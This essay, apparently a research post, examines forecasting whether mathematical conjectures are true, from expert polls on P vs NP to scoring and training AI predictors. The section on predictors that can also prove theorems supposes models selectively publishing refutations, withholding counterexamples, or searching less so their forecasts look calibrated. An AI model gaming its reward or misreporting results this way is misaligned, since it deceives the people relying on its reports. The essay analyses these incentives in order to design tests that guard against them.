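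Some individuals did worse than the crowd. In the mid-1970s Michael Sipser bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold that someone would solve the problem by the end of the century. Sipser paid up, told Gasarch that a solution would take until about 2025, and declined to bet again. By contrast, Stephan Fenner offered to bet \$5,000 against a solution within 5 years, \$1,000 against one within 10, \$500 within 20 and \$200 within 40, and he would have won the first three bets.

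Marius Zimand expected a proof within 10 years if P = NP, and none for at least 100 years if P ≠ NP. The 10 years passed without a proof, so his prediction implies that P ≠ NP.

### A bet that both sides lost

In a regular graph every point has the same number of edges, $d$. Mathematicians measure how well connected the graph is by writing its edges as a table of zeros and ones and computing the table's eigenvalues. The largest is always $d$, and the smaller the others are in size, the harder it is to cut the graph into weakly linked pieces. A graph is *Ramanujan* if all the others lie between $-2\sqrt{d-1}$ and $2\sqrt{d-1}$, which is essentially the best possible for large graphs. (The definition makes an exception for $-d$, which occurs when the points split into two groups with edges only between them.)

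Ramanujan graphs are hard to construct. Peter Sarnak bet that almost no regular graphs are Ramanujan, and Noga Alon bet that almost all are. Alon thought the difficulty reflected the limits of human imagination, since objects that are hard to construct often turn out to be common.

Jiaoyang Huang, Theo McKenzie and Horng-Tzer Yau proved both of them wrong. A randomly selected regular graph is Ramanujan with probability 69%, according to McKenzie's abstract for a Caltech seminar, *Most regular graphs are Ramanujan* (2026). To be Ramanujan, a graph must have its second-largest eigenvalue below the upper limit and its smallest above the lower one. In a large random graph, each condition holds about 83% of the time, almost independently of the other, so both hold about 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83 ≈ 0.69).

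Alon was right that most regular graphs are Ramanujan, but he had bet that almost all of them are. That claim and the opposing one, that almost none are, are both false. A dataset that stored the two claims as negations of each other would have to mark one of them true, and a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance would have assigned zero probability to the actual answer.

Grading either man's prediction more precisely would be hard. Quanta Magazine's *New Proof Settles Decades-Old Bet About Connected Networks* (2025) dates the bet to the late 1980s "according to mathematical legend", and a legend is poor evidence of the bet's wording or of how confident either man was.

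### Do checked cases support a conjecture?

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every $n$ above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). C. Brian Haselgrove disproved this in 1958. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257, so anyone who tested the first 900 million cases would have found no exception.

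The Mertens conjecture is an even stronger warning against relying on numerical evidence. It concerns the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ that are not divisible by any square above 1. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that, for every $n$ above 1, the count of these numbers with an even number of prime factors and the count with an odd number differ by less than $\sqrt n$. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 without finding a specific counterexample, and later computations found none among the first $10^{16}$ cases.

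The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that checked cases give no real support to a claim about all whole numbers. A scientist studying swans can try to sample widely, but every number anyone will ever check is tiny compared with almost all the others. Alexander Paseau replied in 2021 that this skepticism comes in several versions, and he raised difficulties for each.

Each side is partly right. Suppose a forecaster gives a conjecture a 50% chance of being true, a 40% chance of failing somewhere in the first billion cases, and a 10% chance of failing only later. If a computer checks the first billion cases and finds no counterexample, the probability that the conjecture is true rises to 50/60, or 83%. The check is therefore evidence for the conjecture, but all the remaining doubt is about numbers beyond a billion, and the check gives no information about how likely a late failure was in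 the first place.

For some conjectures, there is good reason to expect any counterexample to be small. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. There are 6 ways to write 100 as such a sum, 28 ways for 1,000, 127 for 10,000 and 810 for 100,000. An even number that can't be written this way would most likely be among the smallest, which people have checked. Baker's worry about small numbers therefore applies much less here than to Pólya's conjecture.

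### Treating numbers as if they were random

The argument for Goldbach's conjecture assumes that primes are scattered more or less at random, apart from known patterns. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study this kind of reasoning, which presumes that two quantities are unrelated until someone gives an argument that they are related, and then revises the estimate.

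Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam used a heuristic argument to support Fermat's Last Theorem in 1971 (mentioned in Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024). A simple version estimates how often $a^k+b^k$ is itself a $k$th power.

1. There are about $N^2$ pairs $a$, $b$ between $N$ and $2N$.
2. For each pair, $a^k+b^k$ is roughly $N^k$. Among numbers of that size, about one in $N^{k-1}$ is a $k$th power.
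3. If the sums hit $k$th powers no more often than other numbers do, the expected number of solutions is about $N^2/N^{k-1} = N^{3-k}$, ignoring constant factors.

| Exponent $k$ | Expected solutions each time $N$ doubles | Prediction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | twice as many as before | infinitely many | infinitely many |
| 3 | about the same number | infinitely many | none |
| 4 | half as many | few or none | none |
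| 5 | a quarter as many | few or none | none |

For fourth powers, once a computer has ruled out solutions up to a million, the expected number beyond that is a few millionths. The heuristic thus gives an estimate of how likely the conjecture is to fail beyond the range checked, which Baker says checking does not provide.

The heuristic fails for cubes. Sums of two cubes have an algebraic structure, used in Euler's 18th-century proof, that keeps them from ever being cubes. The method is meant to use the presumption as a first guess and let a specific argument override it, but a forecaster who didn't know Euler's argument would have been confidently wrong.

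The heuristic correctly predicted that the Mertens conjecture is false, although the numerical evidence suggested it was true. About 61% of whole numbers have no square factor. If each of them added or subtracted 1 at random, the total would have a standard deviation of about $0.78\sqrt n$ and would exceed $\sqrt n$ in size about 20% of the time, which would make the conjecture false. But the random model is badly wrong about the details, since it also implies that counterexamples should have turned up early. An expert had to decide whether the long run of confirmed cases showed that the conjecture was true or only that the real total fluctuates less than a random one.

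Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure for such judgments. Their *heuristic estimator* takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns an estimate. They leave open whether any estimator can use the good arguments without also using spurious ones. A follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), explores the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. For example, if it predicts that the next argument will raise its estimate on average, it should raise the estimate now.

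### When nobody can find an algorithm

Richard Karp, who showed in 1972 that many familiar problems are NP-complete, told Gasarch that his only argument for P ≠ NP was that people had tried and failed to find fast algorithms for those problems. Moshe Vardi called a similar argument very weak, because there are so many possible algorithms and researchers have only begun to explore them.

Their disagreement is about one number, the chance $f$ that researchers would have found a fast algorithm by now if one existed. Researchers' failure to find one multiplies the odds of P ≠ NP by $1/(1-f)$. Starting from even odds, $f = 50\%$ gives only a 67% probability that P ≠ NP. A 99% probability requires an $f$ of about 99%.

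The exponential time hypothesis, a related belief from 1999, may have just failed. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes it as widely believed before OpenAI claimed to refute it on October 26, 2026. OpenAI's algorithm is too slow to show that P = NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof checker Lean has checked a slightly weaker version of the result that is enough for the refutation. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, are organizing an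 independent review with Ryan Williams.

Some of Gasarch's respondents also made predictions about this. In 2012 Boaz Barak wrote that SAT, the general version of the problem, "almost certainly requires exponential time to solve". In 2019 Paul Beame found it plausible that P ≠ NP but that a stronger form of the hypothesis was false, and he suggested polling people about both forms. Gasarch said he would include both in his next poll if someone reminded him. If the refutation holds up, that poll would have been one of the best available tests of expert judgment.

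A failed search is even weaker evidence if few people were looking, as was probably true of the unit distance conjecture. In the introduction to the 2012 poll, Lane Hemaspaandra recalls advice, which he attributes to John Hopcroft, to spend Friday afternoons trying to prove P = NP even if you spend the rest of the week trying to prove P ≠ NP.

### VP versus VNP

A month after the claimed refutation, AI systems produced a result that agreed with expert opinion. It concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, which is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum includes every such product. A table with 13 rows has more than six billion of them. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them minus signs, and it can be computed quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot. More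 exactly, he conjectured that any method using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. In complexity theory, this means that the classes VP and VNP are different.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic posted a proof of the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI posted another a few hours later. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (December 3) describes both as verified in Lean and as resolving the conjecture, and quotes the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calling the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". But Anthropic warns in its documentation that no human mathematician has checked its proof, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. Three independently written programs have confirmed Anthropic's formal proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI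 a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), which found no public record of a full expert review. In early December the conjecture was therefore proved by the standard of formal verification but still open by the standard of expert acceptance. The two proofs take different approaches, RBC-Ukraine reports in *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, so a mistake in one would not necessarily affect the other.

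None of Gasarch's polls included a question about VP and VNP, but the 2019 poll included one about whether SAT has polynomial-size circuits, which would mean a fast method tailored to each input length. Of the 99 people who answered, 90 said no. In 2000 Peter Bürgisser proved that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, VP = VNP would give SAT such circuits. Answering no and accepting the generalized Riemann hypothesis therefore implies Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Assuming the new proofs are right, about nine in ten respondents held a view that supported the correct answer.

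Mathematicians had much less warning of when P versus NP would be settled. In June, a post on Fortnow's blog, Computational Complexity (2026), reported that there was no viable approach to the problem and that the attempts based on algebraic geometry had bogged down. In August OpenAI announced a new lower bound for the permanent, which Zvi lists in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. It showed that a formula, which can't reuse its intermediate results, needs at least about $n^4/\log n$ steps. This bound was far short of ruling out every fixed power of $n$ for methods that can reuse intermediate results. In November, after that month's results, Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

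### Why lists of surprises mislead

Hemaspaandra's introduction to the 2012 poll lists three beliefs that most theorists held and later proofs overturned. One was that NL and coNL, two classes of problems that computers can handle with very little memory, are different, but Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved them equal. Hemaspaandra argued, fairly, that the field could also be wrong about P versus NP. But he chose the examples because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often the majority is wrong.

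Mathematicians can also doubt a conjecture that turns out to be true. When Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai posed their "expectation threshold" conjecture about random graphs in 2006, they didn't believe it, according to IAS's *Elegant Six-Page Proof Reveals the Emergence of Random Structure*. Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham proved it more than 15 years later.

Forecasting platforms avoid part of the problem, because users post dated probabilities before anyone knows which conjectures will make news. In December 2024, the Metaculus forecast gave the Riemann hypothesis a 92% chance of being true, and the question may soon be settled. RBC-Ukraine mentions reports of an AI proof but cautions that such work is unconfirmed until independent experts check it. If the proof is right, a 92% forecast will receive a squared-error penalty of only 0.0064. However, the forecast to score would be the last one made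 before the first rumor of a proof, which may be more recent than December 2024.

Mathematicians who publish an ordinary conjecture are predicting that it is true. The random sample of 200 recent conjectures that Jenne and colleagues gave to GPT models is therefore a rough test of how often such predictions are right. At most 83% of the conjectures are true, even by the most generous of the earlier estimates, in which half of the counterexamples are attributed to careless wording. That is below the share of respondents who backed P ≠ NP in 2019. Researchers have tested that conjecture for half a century, whereas some of the 200 may have been scrutinized only by the people who posed them.

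## How would a machine predictor be trained and scored on settled conjectures?

Gasarch's three polls collected a few hundred opinions over 17 years, mostly about one problem. A language model could give probabilities for thousands of conjectures in a day, and suitable lists already exist.

### What Formal Conjectures contains

Formal Conjectures is a library of Lean statements that Firsching and colleagues maintain. In May 2026 it held 2,615 statements, including 1,029 open research conjectures and 836 solved research problems. By the autumn it had 7,559, of which 1,642 were open and 2,923 solved. The rest are textbook exercises and small tests of the definitions. The library often states one problem in several versions, so it has fewer problems than statements. For example, it has 827 open statements from the Erdős list, which had about 650 open problems.

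Many open problems are questions, but Lean checks proofs of claims. In the May version, contributors wrote a placeholder next to the claim, and a solver replaced it with "True" or "False" and proved the answer correct. The library now states the claim itself and tags it as a question, which means a solver may prove either the claim or its negation.

If a question asks for a number, the answer has its own placeholder, and the library specifies in advance what kind of number belongs there. Otherwise the meaning of the question could depend on the answer. Suppose a problem asks for the value of 1/2 × 2. The answer is 1 if the numbers are fractions, but Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 if they are whole numbers, so it would also accept the answer 0.

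The library's tags don't record how likely anyone thought a claim was to be true before it was settled. Most benchmarks of open problems don't either, since they measure only whether a model can solve them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems comes slightly closer, because Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed problems how likely each was to be solvable as stated, and aimed for at least 80%. But the benchmark can only confirm these forecasts, because its checking programs can verify a correct solution but can't show that none exists.

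### A model that forecast its own success

No published study seems to have recorded a model's probabilities that open conjectures were true and then scored those probabilities once the conjectures were settled. The closest study is *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies calculus to curved shapes and spaces. It chose conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and gave a probability for each. Models from the same family then worked on all 100 until September 1.

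After an audit removed 13 conjectures, 87 remained, and the model had solved nine of them:

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The average forecast was 61.7%, but the success rate was 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The forecasts may still have been useful for choosing problems, since a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 71% of the time. But five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems, which weakens this evidence. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such links, the plausible range for the 71% figure was 41% to 91%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

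A forecast of 80% here is the model's estimated chance of settling the conjecture, whether by proof or by counterexample, so the study doesn't test judgment about truth. It could easily have done so by also asking the model for the probability that each conjecture was true. Other people's work settled three more of the 87 after August 12, so 12 of those probabilities would now have labels.

The audit found that eight conjectures on the list had already been settled when the model made its forecasts, and that the list wrongly described five of those as open. Three entries made no clear true-or-false claim. Two others left out a condition, and the model relied on the omission. One of these allowed an exponent to be zero, which turned the main equation into 0 = 0.

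### Steps for a better test

A tester can avoid most of these problems by making the important decisions before the first forecast:

1. Fix the list with a rule that doesn't depend on the forecasts. For example, draw papers at random from OpenConjecture, the weekly updated dataset that Jenne and colleagues sampled, and take one conjecture from each. Search the literature and remove conjectures that someone has already settled.
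2. Freeze the wording. Save the exact text, along with a Lean version if there is one, and have an expert look for missing conditions.
3. Record the probabilities with the date, the model version, the prompt, the tools and the computing budget. Publish them immediately, and add some simple forecasts for comparison, such as 70% for everything.
4. Fix the rule for settlement. Decide which event changes a label, who judges whether an answer addresses the intended question, and what happens if a proof later fails.
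5. Choose the scoring dates in advance, such as the end of every second year, so that nobody can stop the test when the score happens to look good.
6. Report the unsettled conjectures too, including how many there are and what the model predicted for them.

The tester also needs a rule for unusable answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two options for training on news events. One gives a missing or garbled forecast the maximum Brier penalty of 1, and the other gives it 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast. The milder rule would let a model avoid larger penalties by leaving hard questions unanswered, so the tester should report the number of unanswered questions with the score.

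Even with expert review, some frozen statements will be wrong. Firsching and colleagues have corrected 291 statements, and 252 of the errors arose in the translation into Lean. One definition was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, with zeros above its degree, and zero is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition. Any claim about every such polynomial would therefore have been true simply because none existed. The tester should report such cases separately.

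Newer models may have read some of the answers, so Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing conjectures resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. A tester comparing a model from 2026 with one from 2030 could then use only conjectures resolved after the 2030 model's cutoff. Starting a new list every year would keep the supply of conjectures from running out.

### Should the score cover truth, timing or both?

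The most direct approach is to ask the model for the probability that each conjecture is true and score its answer once the conjecture is settled. But this doesn't reward honest forecasts if true and false conjectures have different chances of being settled. In the earlier example with 100 conjectures, forecasting 44% for every conjecture scored better on the settled ones than forecasting 70%, the share of all 100 that were true. A model trained on this score would learn to report the probability that a conjecture is true *given that someone settles it*.

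Asking whether a conjecture will be settled by a date $d$ avoids this problem but does not test whether the predictor can judge truth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* points out that prediction markets meant to estimate whether a statement is true often end up predicting whether someone will prove it.

A joint forecast divides 100% among three outcomes on date $d$: proved, refuted and still open. Suppose the predictor says 20%, 5% and 75%, and a proof appears in time. The logarithmic penalty is

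$$-\ln 0.20 = -\ln 0.25 - \ln\frac{0.20}{0.25}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1.61 = 1.39 + 0.22.$$

The 1.39 is the penalty for giving settlement only a 25% chance, and the 0.22 is the penalty for giving a proof an 80% chance if the conjecture was settled. The joint score combines a timing score for every conjecture with a truth score for the settled ones, and a tester can report the two parts separately.

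The joint score rewards honesty. In the example with 100 conjectures, the honest forecast of 7% proved, 9% refuted and 84% open also scores best. But that forecast doesn't include the 70% chance that a conjecture is true. A tester who wants that number has to ask for it separately, and can check only that it is consistent with the others. For instance, a predictor that gives a conjecture a 20% chance of being proved by 2035 must, to be consistent, give it at least a 20% chance of being true.

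### How many labels are enough?

Suppose a predictor says 80% for many conjectures, but only 70% of them are true. How many labels would it take to notice? By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time and should catch a real error of this size 80% of the time. If $p_0$ is the claimed frequency and $p_1$ the true one, the number of independent labels needed is about

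$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 .$$

With $p_0 = 0.8$ and $p_1 = 0.7$, the top of the fraction is $0.784 + 0.386 = 1.17$ and the bottom is 0.1, so $n$ is 11.7 squared, or about 137. The waits below are for a list of 1,000 open conjectures with a constant hazard rate:

| Claimed | True | Labels needed | Wait at 1% a year | Wait at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
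| 80% | 60% | 36 | 4 years | 6 months |
| 80% | 70% | 137 | 15 years | 2 years |
| 95% | 90% | 185 | 20 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 75% | 528 | 75 years | 9 years |

These waits assume that the predictor assigns the claimed probability to all 1,000 conjectures. If it assigns 80% to only 200 of them, collecting 137 labels from those 200 takes about 116 years at an annual settlement rate of 1% and 14 years at 8%. Pooling all the forecasts would be faster, but overconfidence at 80% could then cancel out underconfidence elsewhere.

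The labels must also be nearly independent. If the prediction errors on every pair of conjectures had a correlation of 0.005, the number of conjectures needed would rise from 137 to more than 400. Above a correlation of 0.0073, no number would be enough.

AI systems could settle some conjectures much sooner. If Adamczewski had recorded the model's probability that each conjecture on the OEIS list was true before each \$50 attempt, the 147 solutions alone might have been enough to distinguish 80% from 70%. The result would apply only to conjectures that a model can settle for \$50.

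### Training on the labels

The simplest way to train a predictor is supervised learning. Each example consists of a conjecture, the evidence available on some date before it was settled, and the eventual outcome. Training adjusts the model to reduce its Brier or logarithmic penalty. This works when the model only has to turn a fixed set of evidence into a probability.

A model that also decides what to read, which cases to compute and how to reason needs reinforcement learning, in which it tries different approaches and receives a reward for each result. The choice of reward matters. Suppose the model says "true" with probability $p$ and "false" otherwise, and gets 1 point for a correct answer. If a share $q$ of such conjectures are true, its average reward is

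$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.7$, a model that answers "true" with probability $p = 0.7$ averages 0.58 points, but one that always answers "true" averages 0.70. Training would therefore push $p$ toward 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) corrects this by subtracting from the score the probability that the model assigned to the answer it gave. The average push on $p$ is then proportional to $q-p$, so it disappears when $p$ reaches 0.7.

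Researchers who train models to forecast news events usually ask for a probability and use the negative Brier score, $-(p-o)^2$, as the reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that does this with open questions, learning from the outcomes as they arrive. The system trained for eight consecutive days, but a similar experiment with famous conjectures might need decades.

Conjectures also provide far less training data. The model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) learned from about 50,000 questions, whereas 1,000 open conjectures supply about ten labels a year at the historical rate of settlement. With so few labels, a large model could memorize the outcomes. Even in ordinary event forecasting, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

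A single outcome is also a poor guide to how good the reasoning was. A model that called the three-variable Jacobian conjecture false for a bad reason would have earned a large reward in July 2026, and training would have reinforced that reasoning. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that such rewards can teach a model to rationalize outcomes.

A small set of clean labels may be more useful for correcting a model than for training one. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the odds implied by the average forecast were about 14 times the actual odds of success. Dividing every forecast's odds by 14 turns 52% into 7% and 82% into 25%. The true rates in those two groups were 5% and 38%, so this one adjustment removes most of the overconfidence. This check uses the same data that produced the correction, so the correction still needs to be tested on a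 new list.

### What happens when the label outlives the model?

If a model forecasts in 2026 that a conjecture is true or false, and a proof arrives in 2036, the forecast can be scored only after people have stopped using the model. The 2026 model's calibration may be weak evidence about its successors.

The label can still help train a newer model if someone has kept the 2026 evidence. The trainer gives the new model that evidence, asks for a fresh probability and compares it with the outcome, so the old forecast isn't needed. The main danger is leakage, because the new model's training data may mention the proof.

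Reusing the old model's reasoning is harder. In reinforcement learning, the trainer can reward the new model for reasoning that the old model produced, but has to weight each example by the new model's probability of producing it divided by the old model's. These weights quickly become extreme. If the new model is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each of 1,000 successive tokens, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004, so a few old examples would dominate the training.

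A trainer might also ask for a new forecast every year and reward all of them once the conjecture is settled. *AlphaBet* (2026) does this for news events, adding up the scores from successive forecast dates. If scores were added up this way for conjectures, one settled after 30 years would count 30 times as much as one settled after one year, even though each supplies only one label. Dividing each conjecture's total by its number of forecasts would fix this.

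### Substitutes while waiting

Partial results arrive sooner than full solutions. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists with $4k$ rows for every positive whole number $k$. They have found examples for every $k$ up to 166, and the Formal Conjectures library lists $k = 167$ as a separate open problem. A predictor could forecast both that case and the general conjecture. But a single example would prove that case, so an early label is more likely to be "proved".

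It is also unclear how much a partial result should change the forecast for the full conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this question about Yitang Zhang's theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The theorem is clearly progress toward the twin prime conjecture, but nobody has a formula for how much more likely it makes the conjecture.

Consistency between related statements provides feedback without any new mathematics. Suppose a predictor gives the general Hadamard conjecture 60% and the case $k = 167$ only 50%. This is impossible, since the general conjecture implies the case. Moving both to 55% improves the total Brier penalty whatever the truth is:

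| Truth | Penalty at 60% and 50% | Penalty at 55% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Only the case true | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Both false | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The improvement is certain but usually small.

A later and better forecast can also stand in for the outcome. *ForecastBench* (2024) does this for unresolved questions from prediction markets by measuring the squared distance between a model's forecast and the latest crowd forecast. The method works if the later forecast is calibrated. For a group of conjectures to which it gives the probability $m$, an earlier forecast of $p$ will have an average Brier penalty of

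$$(p-m)^2 + m(1-m).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $p$, so the squared distance ranks forecasts in the same order as the eventual score. Crowd forecasts also tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer, but a conjecture has no such date and usually no crowd. A tester would have to use a later model's estimate instead. If that model assigns 90% to conjectures of which only 70% are true, the predictor will learn to give them 90% too, and its eventual penalty will be 0.25 instead of 0.21. The few conjectures that get settled are therefore most valuable as a check on the later model.

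Another option is to grade the model's reasoning against a checklist. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses this approach for other kinds of forecasts. For a conjecture, the checklist might include looking for small counterexamples and considering the known special cases. This gives feedback immediately, but a model can satisfy the checklist without getting better at predicting whether conjectures are true.

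### When the predictor can also prove theorems

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the weather, a model that predicts whether conjectures are true may also be able to settle them, which would let it affect which of its forecasts get scored.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a theorem prover that estimates its chance of success on each theorem and cuts its search from ten steps to two when the estimate is below 10%. Using the model GPT-6 Luna, the prover gave 29 theorems estimates below 10% and solved one of them. Without the cuts, it solved five more theorems overall. If all five were among those 29, the success rate on them without the cuts would have been 21%, so the low estimates were accurate partly because the prover searched less. Something similar may have happened in the study by Khaitan and colleagues, who acknowledge that unequal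 effort could have contributed to the ranking.

Selective publication can hide a model's forecasting errors. Suppose a model gives many conjectures an 80% chance of being true, then proves 32 of them and refutes 18. Its forecasts were too high, since only 64% of the settled conjectures were true. But if it publishes all the proofs and only eight of the refutations, 80% of the published conjectures are true and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

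The reward can give a model an incentive to settle some conjectures and not others. Under the negative Brier score, the highest possible reward is zero, which is also the reward for an unsettled conjecture, so a model would never gain by settling one. Adding 0.25 to the reward for each settled forecast, so that a 50% forecast receives zero, creates a different problem. If the model rated a conjecture at 95%, its reward would be almost 0.25 if the conjecture were proved and about −0.65 if it were refuted. The model would therefore gain by proving conjectures it is confident about and withholding counterexamples to them. Adding a constant changes these incentives without changing what probability the model should report.

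A model may also find a proof before it makes its forecast. *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) describes a similar situation in a betting market, where someone who has secretly proved a theorem should bet as much as possible that a proof will appear. A forecast near 100% from a model with a proof is useful, but it shows skill at proving theorems rather than judgment about conjectures the model can't prove. The tester should ask the model to submit any proof along with its forecast, and score forecasts that come with proofs separately.

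The best protection is to separate forecasting from proving. Another system can attempt the conjectures without access to the forecasts, with equal budgets for proof and refutation, and the tester can publish every result. If the budget is too small to attempt them all, the tester can choose some at random. The forecasts then can't influence which conjectures the system attempts, although true ones may still be easier or harder to settle than false ones.

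## What do settled conjectures say about statements that are never settled?

A predictor learns from conjectures that have been proved or refuted. If the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, the true conjectures in this set are exactly the ones that have been proved. A model could therefore learn to predict whether someone will prove a conjecture instead of whether it is true, and score just as well on settled conjectures.

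A statement can be true but have no proof from a given set of axioms. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent (never leads to a contradiction), then it can't prove its own consistency. Nearly all mathematicians believe that it is consistent. A model that predicts truth should therefore give the statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" a probability close to 100%, while a model that predicts whether Peano arithmetic proves the statement should give a probability close to 0%. A true statement can also go unproved because its proof is too long for anyone to find.

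Asking about a conjecture's negation can show whether a model is predicting truth or proof. If the model gives the conjecture 60% and the negation 10%, the numbers are inconsistent as probabilities of truth, which should add up to 100%, but they make sense as forecasts of proofs because there may be a 30% chance that nobody ever proves either. A total of 100% doesn't show that the model predicts truth, however. For every settled conjecture, mathematicians have proved either the statement or its negation, so a model trained on such pairs will learn to make its answers add up to 100%, even if it is estimating the chance that each is proved *given that* someone settles the question.

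### The continuum hypothesis

Georg Cantor proved in the 1870s that there are more real numbers (points on a line) than whole numbers, although both sets are infinite. His 1878 conjecture that no set has a size in between is called the continuum hypothesis, or CH.

Gödel showed that if ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, is consistent, it can't refute the continuum hypothesis (CH). In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that, under the same assumption, ZFC can't prove CH either. Together the two results settled whether ZFC can decide CH, but not whether CH is true. *Who Proved the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis?* (Callard and Yourgrau, 2026) discusses why Cohen usually gets credit for the whole independence result when he proved only half of it.

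Both proofs use models, which are collections of objects that obey all the axioms. If CH holds in one model and fails in another, the axioms can't settle it. Gödel started with a model and kept only the sets that explicit definitions produce step by step, and CH holds among those. Cohen invented forcing, a method for enlarging a model, and used it to add so many real numbers that another infinite size lay between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the reals. In *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012), Joel David Hamkins compares CH to a light switch, because set theorists can make it true or false, again and again, by moving to ever larger models.

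Whether CH still has a truth value is disputed. Hamkins describes the two main positions in *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011). On the *universe view*, there is only one real universe of sets, CH is either true or false in it, and Cohen's result shows only that our axioms are too weak to settle which. Gödel held a view like this, and believed that CH was false even though he had proved that the axioms couldn't refute it. Outside mathematics, it is easy to accept that a question can have an answer nobody can find. A mailing-list post, *Tim Chow on Bivalence and Unknowability*, gives the example of whether an even number of elephants died on this day 1,000 years ago.

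Hamkins defends the *multiverse view*, which holds that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets. On this view, CH is true in some universes and false in others, and detailed knowledge of where it holds and fails is the answer to the question of whether CH is true. *Truth in Mathematics* (Koellner, 2022) describes a common comparison with geometry, where mathematicians stopped asking which geometry was the true one after they discovered non-Euclidean geometries.

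People who hold the universe view hope to find a new axiom that is clearly true and decides CH. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* presents the set theorist Hugh Woodin's case against CH and also a parallel case for it. Hamkins thinks no such axiom will persuade people, because it would rule out universes that set theorists know well and regard as legitimate. A defender of the universe view can reply that working with these models doesn't make them rival universes, since mathematicians can also build models of non-Euclidean geometry inside ordinary Euclidean space.

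Settled conjectures can't help decide between the universe and multiverse views. If ZFC proves a statement, it is true in the single universe and in every universe of the multiverse, so both views assign it the same label. We also can't score a forecaster who gave CH 70% in 1950, because the forecast has a correct score that nobody knows on the universe view, and no single outcome to compare it with on the multiverse view. A different question, whether anyone would prove or refute CH from ZFC, was answered in 1963.

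### If Goldbach's conjecture were independent, it would be true

For many conjectures about whole numbers, independence would reveal the answer. Take Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes.

1. If the conjecture is false, some even number $N$ above 2 is not the sum of two primes.
2. There are only finitely many ways to split $N$ into two positive whole numbers, so a computer could check them all.
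3. Written out, that calculation is a refutation of the conjecture, and it uses only basic arithmetic.
4. So if the axioms include basic arithmetic and can't refute the conjecture, it is true.

A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC would therefore show that the conjecture is true. Cohen's method of forcing couldn't prove this independence, because forcing adds no new whole numbers and so can't change which of them are sums of two primes.

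This requires an exception to the rule that the label "independent" gives no outcome. "Independent" should count as an outcome of 1 for conjectures that a single checkable counterexample would refute, such as the 25 that Bloom's site marks as "falsifiable".

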